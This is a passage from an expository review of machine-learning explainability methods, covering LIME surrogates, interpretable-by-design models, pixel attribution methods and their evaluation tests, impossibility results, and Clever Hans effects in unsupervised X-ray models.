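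Ribeiro and colleagues point out that their method cannot explain some behaviour. For example, no selection of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". And if the model's output is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it, although a high loss will indicate the poor fit.

They also tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew which features each model used. LIME recovered over 90% of those features on average. But these models are far simpler than a neural network, and a logistic regression is already close to the linear form that LIME fits.

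In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. It used features from a neural network, and its 20 training photographs had snow behind every wolf and no husky. Before seeing LIME's highlights, 12 of 27 graduate students suspected that the classifier relied on snow, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted it fell from ten to three.

### When 90% fidelity misses what matters

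A small example shows what a fidelity score can hide. Suppose a network has three independent inputs, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and computes

f = 3x₁ + x₂x₃.

The output has a variance of 10, of which 3x₁ contributes 9 and x₂x₃ contributes 1. The product x₂x₃ is 1 if x₂ and x₃ agree and −1 if they differ. Knowing only one of them does not help predict the product, so a linear model cannot capture any of it. The best linear surrogate is therefore 3x₁, which explains 90% of the variance.

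When x₁ is 1, the network outputs 4 in half the cases and 2 in the other half, but the surrogate always outputs 3, so it explains none of the difference. If x₁ records whether a loan applicant has a job, and a lender only considers people with jobs, the surrogate can't explain why one applicant scored higher than another.

Fitting the surrogate locally, as LIME does, only partly helps. Suppose the copies are the eight possible inputs and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1). If each reversed value divides a copy's weight by 3, the best fit is 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.25. If each reversal divides the weight by 99, the coefficients of x₂ and x₃ rise to 0.98, and with equal weights they are zero. Each fit is the best for its own neighbourhood, so whether x₂ appears to matter depends on the width the analyst chooses. Even the narrowest fit is wrong about how x₂ and x₃ interact. It predicts that reversing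 both lowers the output by almost 4, but the output stays the same.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's random sampling as one source of uncertainty. Correlated features in real data add ambiguity, because several linear models can fit the same local behaviour equally well.

### Fidelity to the network and accuracy on the task

Eshbaugh (2025, revised 2026), in *Faithful to What?*, studied how much of a network's predictive skill survives in a linear surrogate. The study defines a linearity score,

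λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where g is the best linear surrogate for the network f. This is the share of variance from the example above, so that network has a score of 0.9. Eshbaugh then compared three models on each data set: a linear baseline trained on the data, a neural network, and a linear surrogate trained to imitate the network. The measure of accuracy was R², the share of the variance in the true values that a model's predictions explain.

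The first data set was artificial, with y = x sin x plus noise, for x between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetric about zero, so a straight line cannot capture it. The network reached an R² of 0.98, while the baseline's R², the surrogate's R² and the linearity score were all about −0.01.

On medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, which suggests that the surrogate imitated the network closely. But the surrogate predicted the costs with an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the baseline, a line fitted directly to the data. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage lay in the part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed.

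Some of this result is true by definition, because no linear model can beat the best linear fit to the same data. A linear surrogate therefore cannot recover what a network gains by being nonlinear. The size of the shortfall is harder to explain. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the data on which Eshbaugh scored them, the gap of 0.11 between them would come from a linear pattern in the network's errors, and a simple linear correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. A well-trained network is unlikely to have such a large linear pattern in its errors, so the gap may partly reflect how the surrogate was fitted or differences between training and test data.

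The third experiment concerned house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income distribution and also tested them on the two ends. Eshbaugh gives these results, with errors as root-mean-square errors:

| Homes, by income | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
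| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

At the top, the network's error was nearly 80% higher than in the middle, and the surrogate predicted better than the network did. Fidelity hardly changed, so an analyst could not have used it to tell that the network had passed its knowledge limits. At the bottom, the network predicted almost as well as in the middle, but fidelity fell by more than half. An analyst who had checked the surrogate only on typical homes would not have known that it described the network poorly there.

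A surrogate is meant to match the network's outputs, including its mistakes, so it can be faithful even if it performs poorly on the task. But a high fidelity score is evidence only that the two models agree on average over the inputs tested. The few per cent of inputs on which they disagree may include the cases that made the network worth using.

### Rudin's case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts, hospitals and other institutions should use models that people can read instead of relying on such explanations. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users cannot tell which ones. If it agreed every time, it could replace the model. This argument is strongest against surrogates for a whole model, since an explanation of a single prediction can be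 correct without being able to replace the model.

Rudin argues that even a surrogate that agrees perfectly with a model may not explain it, because the surrogate can use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so COMPAS may use those two and not race. The linear model would then describe a pattern in the scores but not how COMPAS produced them.

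Complicated models also make mistakes more likely, and an explanation won't fix them. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, over half of the forms will contain an error. The score also doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Her alternative for the same task is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising the share of training cases it gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, each additional rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases.

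However, COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed it from surveys and Rudin herself says it would probably be readable if its owner published it. She argues more generally that a finite data set usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a readable model. This is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists or that anyone can find it in reasonable time.

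Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how well readable models perform on the task.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, take the other side in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016). They agree that a readable model is preferable when it is equally accurate, but they consider using only such models "often a severe limitation". Which side is right depends largely on the data.

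For tables of meaningful features, such as age and income, the evidence mostly favours Rudin. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more from readable results that exposed errors in the data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by only a limited margin. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability for additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Their own experiments, on 216 data sets, compared readable models with one another rather than with black boxes. Models designed to be especially compact took much longer to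 train.

Images and language are harder, because one pixel means nothing by itself and a word's meaning depends on its context. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of one sparrow with the head of another, and adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. But a neural network still computes the similarities, so a user can see that two heads were scored as similar without knowing what the score is based on.

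For language models, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) states that readable designs typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. The newer *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* suggests that the gap may be modest. It presents Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from Guide Labs. The model's last layer before the output consists of concepts from a library of over 33,000 that Guide Labs built for it. The score for each candidate word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder.

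Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times more computation in training. In smaller experiments, the performance lost by adding the concept layer did not grow with scale. This is good evidence that the loss is not large at 8 billion weights, but for the largest models that conclusion is a projection. The exact sum also begins only at the concept layer, so it does not show how the billions of weights below that layer determined which concepts were present.

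### Computing the explanation first

In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) propose a design in which the network computes the explanation and then builds the prediction from it. They call an explanation "aligned" if the model itself produces it, it refers only to fully interpretable features, and a simple operation turns it directly into the prediction. LIME's coefficients fail the first condition because the network never used them.

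An ordinary network also ends with a weighted sum, but it applies fixed coefficients to internal features whose meaning nobody knows. Lobet and Chiaromonte turn this around. Their networks, called PiNets, compute a new set of coefficients for every input and apply them to features that a person has chosen:

ŷ = a + Σ πᵢ(x) zᵢ.

Here zᵢ is a known feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, πᵢ(x) is its coefficient for the input x, and a is a constant. For an image, the network's encoder extracts information and its decoder turns it into a map with one coefficient per pixel. The network multiplies each pixel by its coefficient, and the total determines the answer.

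Lobet and Chiaromonte tested PiNets on detecting whether artificial images of squares, circles and triangles contained a triangle. They scored each map by how much of the triangles it picked out and how much of the rest it ignored. Before any tuning, all but one version of PiNets did considerably better than a standard heat-map method. Once the researchers chose the best cut-off for each model, PiNets matched that method only with extra techniques, such as averaging ten networks. Showing the network the correct map for just 25 training images improved the results substantially. PiNets took about twice as long to train as an ordinary network.

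### What the coefficients leave unexplained

The final sum in a PiNet is easy to follow, but the coefficients come from a neural network. In Lobet and Chiaromonte's own description, the design moves the black box from the features to the coefficients. The earlier example shows how much can remain hidden there. Each row of this table describes a different way to compute 3x₁ + x₂x₃ as a sum of coefficients times inputs:

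| Coefficients of x₁, x₂ and x₃ | Contributions at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|
| 3, x₃, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
| 3, 0, x₂ | 3, 0, 1 |
| 3 + x₁x₂x₃, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |

All three networks give the same output for every input, and each explanation correctly describes its own network's last step. In the first row, x₃ contributes nothing to the sum, but reversing it lowers the output from 4 to 2 because x₃ sets the coefficient of x₂. In the last row, all the network's computation goes into a single coefficient, and the explanation attributes the entire output to x₁.

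Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, recognised this problem in an earlier design of the same type. They wrote that without further constraints, such a model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network. Their remedy is a training penalty that pushes each coefficient towards the rate at which the output changes with its feature. In the example, if the inputs could vary continuously, these rates at (1, 1, 1) would be 3, 1 and 1. If the coefficients equalled these rates, the contributions would add up to 5, but the output is 4. The coefficients therefore can't always match the rates exactly, and the designer has to choose how much accuracy to give up for a closer match.

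The extreme case also occurs in practice. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained one version of their network with a very simple decoder. It classified the images accurately, but its maps were hardly better than chance at finding triangles, even though the explanation still came before the prediction and added up to it exactly. The researchers think the encoder had already computed the answer and the decoder merely passed it on through the coefficients.

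Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found the same failure in a related design, in which one network selects a few input features and a second predicts from those alone. When the two were trained together on handwritten digits, they reached 96% accuracy with a single selected pixel per image. Since one pixel cannot show which digit an image contains, the first network must have classified the digit itself and encoded it in the pixel's position. To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor on randomly selected features, so that it cannot learn the code, and check whether it can still predict from the first network's selections.

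They also proved that these designs can leave out features that only determine which other features matter, as x₃ does in the first row of the table. In their medical example, that feature is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. The best predictor of a patient's risk of death may be heart imaging when troponin is abnormal and a chest X-ray when it is normal. The explanation would list findings from one scan but omit the blood test that determined which scan to use.

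The coefficients are most informative when someone can check them directly. In a second experiment, Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a PiNet to estimate the flooded area in satellite images, using only the total area in each image as a label. The network assigns each pixel a value for water and adds up the values, so its map accounts for the estimate exactly. Anyone can compare that map with the image. The PiNet detected 80% of the water, compared with 90% for a network trained on pixel-by-pixel labels. If the PiNet mistakes a shadow for water, the map shows where the error is and how much it adds to the estimate. An analyst would still have to explain the encoder and decoder to find out why the network made the mistake.

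## Heat maps that score the inputs of an image classifier

A PiNet's map adds up to its estimate because its designers built the network that way. Most image classifiers don't produce a map, so researchers calculate one after training. The classifier outputs a score for each class, such as "espresso" or "baboon". The researcher picks a class, calculates a number for each pixel that is meant to reflect the pixel's contribution to that class's score, and displays the numbers as colours over the photograph. Some maps use different colours for positive and negative numbers, while others show only the size of the numbers.

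### Three ways to score a pixel

The simplest heat map is a gradient map. If S(x) is the class score for the image x, pixel i gets the number

Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ,

which is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network calculates this for all pixels. For a linear model S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is just the weights, (w₁, w₂).

The gradient can be zero even for a feature that determined the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a tiny network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is 0, even though changing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

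Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the actual input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½, which multiplied by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. For a real network, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

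The scores from integrated gradients always add up to S(x) − S(x′), the change in output from the baseline to the input. This property is called completeness.

Shapley values, the game-theory rule that NEON's scores follow when there are two clusters, are also complete. To calculate them for a model, start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If v(A) is the output when only the features in the set A are present, and there are n features, then

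φᵢ = Σ [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × [v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)],

where the sum runs over all sets A that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in A come before i. An image with 10,000 pixels has 10,000! orders, so programs approximate the result. The best-known family of approximations is SHAP.

Two complete methods can divide the same total differently. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of its two input features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the scores (1, 0), because the first feature is always the smaller along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values are computed by switching the features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, then averaging over both orders. The output changes only at the second switch, so the scores are (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues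 call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

Shapley values also depend on how an absent feature is defined. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common definitions, which are equivalent only if the features are independent. Suppose a model outputs x₁, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and x₂ always equals x₁. For the input (1, 1), the output is ½ above its average. The first definition replaces absent features with random draws, so x₁ gets the whole ½ and x₂ gets nothing. The second fills in values consistent with the features present. Either feature alone then determines the output, so each gets ¼. The second definition therefore gives credit to a feature the model never uses, but the first requires running the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data.

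Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients using axioms, or properties that any attribution method should have. One axiom is that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same scores. Scores that satisfy it cannot depend on how a network calculates its outputs, so at best they are faithful to the relation between inputs and outputs, not to the mechanism. Relevance propagation, the method behind NEON, violates this axiom because it follows the network's layers.

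The original claim that a few axioms single out this type of method has counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other sets of axioms do single out integrated gradients. Their proofs show that it is the only method that satisfies each set, but not that its scores are useful for a given purpose.

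### Randomising the network

A heat map can look convincing without depending on anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the network's learned weights with random values. If a method gives the same map for a trained network and a random one, the map cannot help explain what the network learned or why it makes mistakes.

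They took Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the layer nearest the output to the layer nearest the input. They recalculated the maps at each stage. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

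Gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. This method calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each unit as it works backward through the network, which produces crisp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are made by multiplying Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together, hardly changed either.

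Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The two looked very similar, although an edge detector doesn't use a neural network. They also shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, even though the labels were now unrelated to the digits.

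The result for integrated gradients was less clear. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline comes from the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula, which does not depend on the network. With a black baseline, for example, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left this factor out, and integrated gradients responded to randomisation, as did the other methods it tested that don't modify the gradients.

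### Objections to the randomisation test

A heat map that looks the same for a trained network and one with random weights may be correct for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even a random network mostly responds to the digit. They created tasks where a trained network should use only part of the image. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for untrained networks, but only the espresso for the trained one.

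Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the network in some cases. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps, and the network in the espresso task was only about 77% accurate, so it may not always have used the right photograph. In a similar task with digits and shapes, the networks were 99% accurate, so it is more certain what the maps should show. Neither result helps a developer who is working with an ordinary photograph, because guided backpropagation may then give nearly the same map whatever the network has learned.

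Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two problems with using the test to rank methods. First, the test favors noisy maps. SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, is close to zero for two unrelated maps of random speckle, so a method that outputs speckle gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may partly explain why they did well.

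The second problem is that a partly randomised network keeps some of its original behaviour. The network ResNet-34 has connections that skip layers, so information can bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful map of the altered network should then resemble the old one. Even without such connections, parts of the image that strongly activate the intact lower layers will probably still contribute a lot to the output when the layers above are randomised.

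Binder and colleagues also replaced highly scored patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how much the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat gradient maps and integrated gradients. The randomisation test had suggested the opposite for guided backpropagation. Five of the six researchers had helped develop relevance propagation. The team acknowledges that the blurring test is imperfect too, but their objection to the randomisation test's ranking doesn't depend on it. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds at all, not to compare methods that pass.

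Researchers now mostly use the test in this limited way. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still randomises the whole network but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as an extra check and reports a poor result for one of its own methods. Randomising the last three layers barely changed how that method's maps ranked the pixels (a correlation of about 1.00). The maps may still describe the lower layers, but they can reveal very little about how the last three layers determine the class.

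Dembinsky and colleagues describe a test that changes the input and the network together without changing the network's behaviour. The heat map should then stay the same too. For example, a tester can add 1 to every input value and have the network subtract it again. Integrated gradients with a baseline fixed at 0 can then give different scores, just as k-means scores that use zero as a reference point change when temperatures are converted from Celsius to kelvin.

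### Removing pixels

A removal test checks a heat map by removing the pixels it scores as most important, for example by replacing patches of the image with blurred copies. If the map is correct, removing these pixels should change the network's output more than removing others. But blurring a patch, like covering it with a grey square, may make the network fail simply because the altered image is strange.

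*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

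Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining the network after every removal, a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). On artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative, they tested the worst possible ranking, with the useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

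Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of the pixels when tested with ROAR on photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, did much better.

Although retraining solves one problem, it tests a different network from the one the map was supposed to explain. Suppose a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them, so a faithful map highlights the snow. If the researchers remove the snow and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise the wolf itself and stay accurate. Under ROAR, the faithful map would then count as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ and that the test can miss features when other features carry the same information.

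The test's result also depends on the shape of the area removed. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in one data set without using a heat map or any other information about the network. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels, but 28% when they removed a single random rectangle. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, whereas a rectangle can cover the bird's whole head.

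A map that highlights large connected areas therefore has an advantage. Song and colleagues blurred maps from several methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet the blurred maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later version of the test designed to reduce its biases. So a good score on either test is weak evidence that a map is faithful, particularly when the competing maps differ in smoothness.

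### When maps disagree

Users often face several maps that differ, with no reliable test to choose between them. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the same research compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They also cite demonstrations that people can manipulate such explanations while barely changing the model's predictions.

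Two maps can disagree and still both be correct under their own definitions, as (1, 0) and (½, ½) are in the example with the smaller of two inputs. But a user who sees only one map cannot tell that another standard method would have divided the credit differently.

Maps from one method can also differ between networks trained for the same task. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify recordings of the heart's electrical activity and differed only in the random seed used in training. The correlation between their maps averaged about 0.52. The study treats this as a failure of consistency, on the grounds that equivalent networks should produce the same maps. However, networks with similar accuracy can use different evidence, and faithful maps would then have to differ.

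*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a short proof that the conflict between faithfulness and stability is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Suppose one good model relies more on feature A than on feature B, and an equally good model relies more on B. Faithful rankings for the two models would differ, but a stable ranking is the same for both, so it must be wrong about one of them unless it leaves A and B unranked. The researchers checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. They propose averaging the scores over many models, which makes the ranking more stable. However, the averaged ranking describes a group of models and may be wrong about the one that made the decision.

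### What complete scores cannot reveal

Even a single model and a single method can leave a user guessing. Take a model with one input, which moves from a baseline of 0 to 1, and compare two possibilities for the model:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x².

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so every complete method must give x, the only feature, a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is 3 − 4 = −1. Raising x to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.88. If x were a loan applicant's savings and the output a credit score, the applicant could not tell from the attribution whether saving more would help.

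*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem is general. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of the other two models' scores. The theorem also assumes that the set of models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

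Under these assumptions, two networks can behave in opposite ways near an input and still get identical scores. Someone who has only the scores must treat both networks the same way. If they correctly conclude that increasing a feature raises the output in 80% of cases for the first network, they will also conclude this in 80% of cases for the second, where it is false. The scores are then no more helpful than random guessing.

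Adding more features doesn't help. Suppose a model applies either f or g to each of a thousand features and adds up the results. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both score each feature by the change in its own function between the baseline and the input, which is 1 for both f and g. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such models, one for every combination of directions, and all of them get the same thousand scores. This is possible because complete scores add up to the total change in output from the baseline to the input, and a flexible model's behaviour elsewhere along the way can offset whatever it does near the input.

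The theorem shows that the scores alone cannot be relied on for common purposes such as predicting what a model does near an input, detecting features it should not be using, and advising people how to change a decision. It shows that the scores can fail at these tasks, but not that they fail for every trained network.

Extra knowledge about the model can make the scores useful again. In a linear model, for example, integrated gradients gives each feature its weight times its distance from the baseline, so someone who knows the model is linear can work out the effect of any change to the input.

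The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. The gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, so it distinguishes the two models. But a gradient is only reliable for small changes. For g, extrapolating from the gradient implies that reducing x from 1 to 0.5 will raise the output by 0.5, but the output is 1 at both points.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. Two runs are enough to find out whether raising x to 1.1 increases the output. This works for a few features that a person can change, such as savings. It is harder for photographs because there are far too many combinations of pixels to try, and the user again has to decide which altered images are realistic.

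### Attributions for a precise question

The score of 1 for g correctly measures how much the output changed as x went from 0 to 1. It misleads only when someone reads it as the effect of a small increase in x. Sarpong and Commey defend attributions on these grounds. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report, so that readers know what the scores refer to. This makes a map a definite claim that others can check, but not necessarily a useful one, since few doctors need to know why a scan scores higher than a black image.

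A precise question must also specify whether it is about the model or the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises popular methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, for giving importance to "suppressor" variables, which are statistically unrelated to what the model predicts. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the same noise alone, and the model outputs x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. x₂ reveals nothing about the signal by itself, so a doctor looking for signs of disease should ignore it. But the model does use x₂, so a score of zero would be unfaithful. The criticism is therefore a good reason not to draw conclusions about the disease from a heat map, but it isn't evidence that the map is wrong about the model.

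The same distinction matters for tests with known correct answers. Lobet and Chiaromonte knew where every triangle was in the images they used for PiNets in 2026, but the triangles' positions show where a network should look, which may not be where it does look. The espresso task has the same weakness to the extent that the network makes mistakes. Researchers can be certain of the correct map only if they know how the network works.

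Other researchers have recently looked for maps that do well on many tests at once. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability*, proved that one way of explaining a model can be optimal under ten measures of faithfulness. This is compatible with Shanklin and colleagues' proof that measures can rank explanations in opposite order, because two measures can have the same best explanation and rank the rest differently. In the review containing "terrible" and "awful", highlighting one word gave conflicting results for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but highlighting both words is perfect on both measures.

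Guo and colleagues then trained a neural network to produce such explanations. It learns partly from the optimal solution and partly from the output of existing methods, after a filter removes duplicates and explanations with low faithfulness scores. The proof applies to the ideal explanation, which the trained network only approximates, so its maps still need testing on the model they are meant to explain. The ten measures also depend on altering the input, so they carry the same risk of creating images the model has never encountered.

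## Chest X-rays and factory parts: unsupervised models that are right for the wrong reason

People often use heat maps to catch a model that gets right answers from an irrelevant cue, like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's unintended gestures (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*). Ordinary tests miss the effect because the cue is usually in the test data too.

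The wolf classifier was supervised, and it learned to use snow because snow was correlated with the label "wolf". Unsupervised models have no labels to learn false cues from, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) found that several of them still relied on such cues. The preprint appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as "Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models". Developers often build many classifiers on one unsupervised network, so a fault in the network can spread to them.

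### Explaining why two images are similar

Some of these networks turn an image x into a list of numbers, Φ(x), called its representation. Like Crabbé and van der Schaar, Kauffmann and colleagues explain an inner product of two such lists, in this case the similarity of two different images:

y = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩.

They use BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues introduced in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020). It splits the similarity between two images into contributions from pairs of features, one from each image, because a feature of one image adds to the similarity only if it matches something in the other.

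Suppose an X-ray has two features, the strength of a shadow on the lungs (x₁) and the amount of printed text (x₂), and the network's representation is (x₁ + x₂, 2x₂). The X-ray (2, 1) then becomes (3, 2), the X-ray (1, 1) becomes (2, 2), and their similarity is 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10. Multiplying out the brackets divides the 10 among four pairs:

| | Shadow in second X-ray | Text in second X-ray |
|---|---|---|
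| Shadow in first X-ray | 2 | 2 |
| Text in first X-ray | 1 | 5 |

Half of the similarity comes from both X-rays having text. Erasing the text from the second X-ray removes the right-hand column, which sums to 7, so the similarity falls from 10 to 3.

A deep network isn't linear, so BiLRP needs layer-wise relevance propagation, which NEON also uses to pass scores back to the inputs. BiLRP runs it separately for each image and each entry of the representation. If feature i contributes R_im to entry m for the first image, and feature j contributes R′_jm for the second, the pair's score is

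R_ij = Σ_m R_im R′_jm.

In the example, text contributes 1 to the first entry and 2 to the second in both X-rays, so the text pair gets 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

Eberle and colleagues proved that the scores add up to the similarity for a common type of network, provided it has no added constants, but most trained networks do have them. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes the method as essentially a linear approximation around a reference input, so erasing text from a real X-ray might not change the similarity by the amount the scores indicate. The pictures also simplify the scores, because two images of 224 by 224 pixels form about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore combine pixels into patches and leave out the weakest links.

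Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a task with a known answer. They trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences until it made almost no errors, then checked whether BiLRP's scores linked the matching digits. BiLRP came closer to the correct links than three simpler methods. One of its parameters worked best at a small nonzero value, which they could find only because they knew the correct links. The test also relies on the assumption that these links are the right explanation for any network with the right outputs, so it can't show whether BiLRP describes the network's internal steps.

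### Printed text on chest X-rays

PubMedCLIP is a network trained to match radiology images with their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues count it as unsupervised because its training doesn't use labels for a specific task. They trained a linear classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19, imitating the early pandemic, when few X-rays of infected patients were available. Most of the negative X-rays came from a single hospital's archive, collected by 2015. All the positive X-rays and the remaining negatives came from a public GitHub collection gathered from many sources.

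The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative X-rays, was 88.6%. It classified every test image from the hospital archive correctly. On the GitHub images, however, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in ten of the 25 negatives (40%). With so few negatives, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%.

BiLRP attributed the similarity between positive X-rays to annotations printed on them. The classifier inherits this, because its score can be written as a weighted sum of similarities to the training images:

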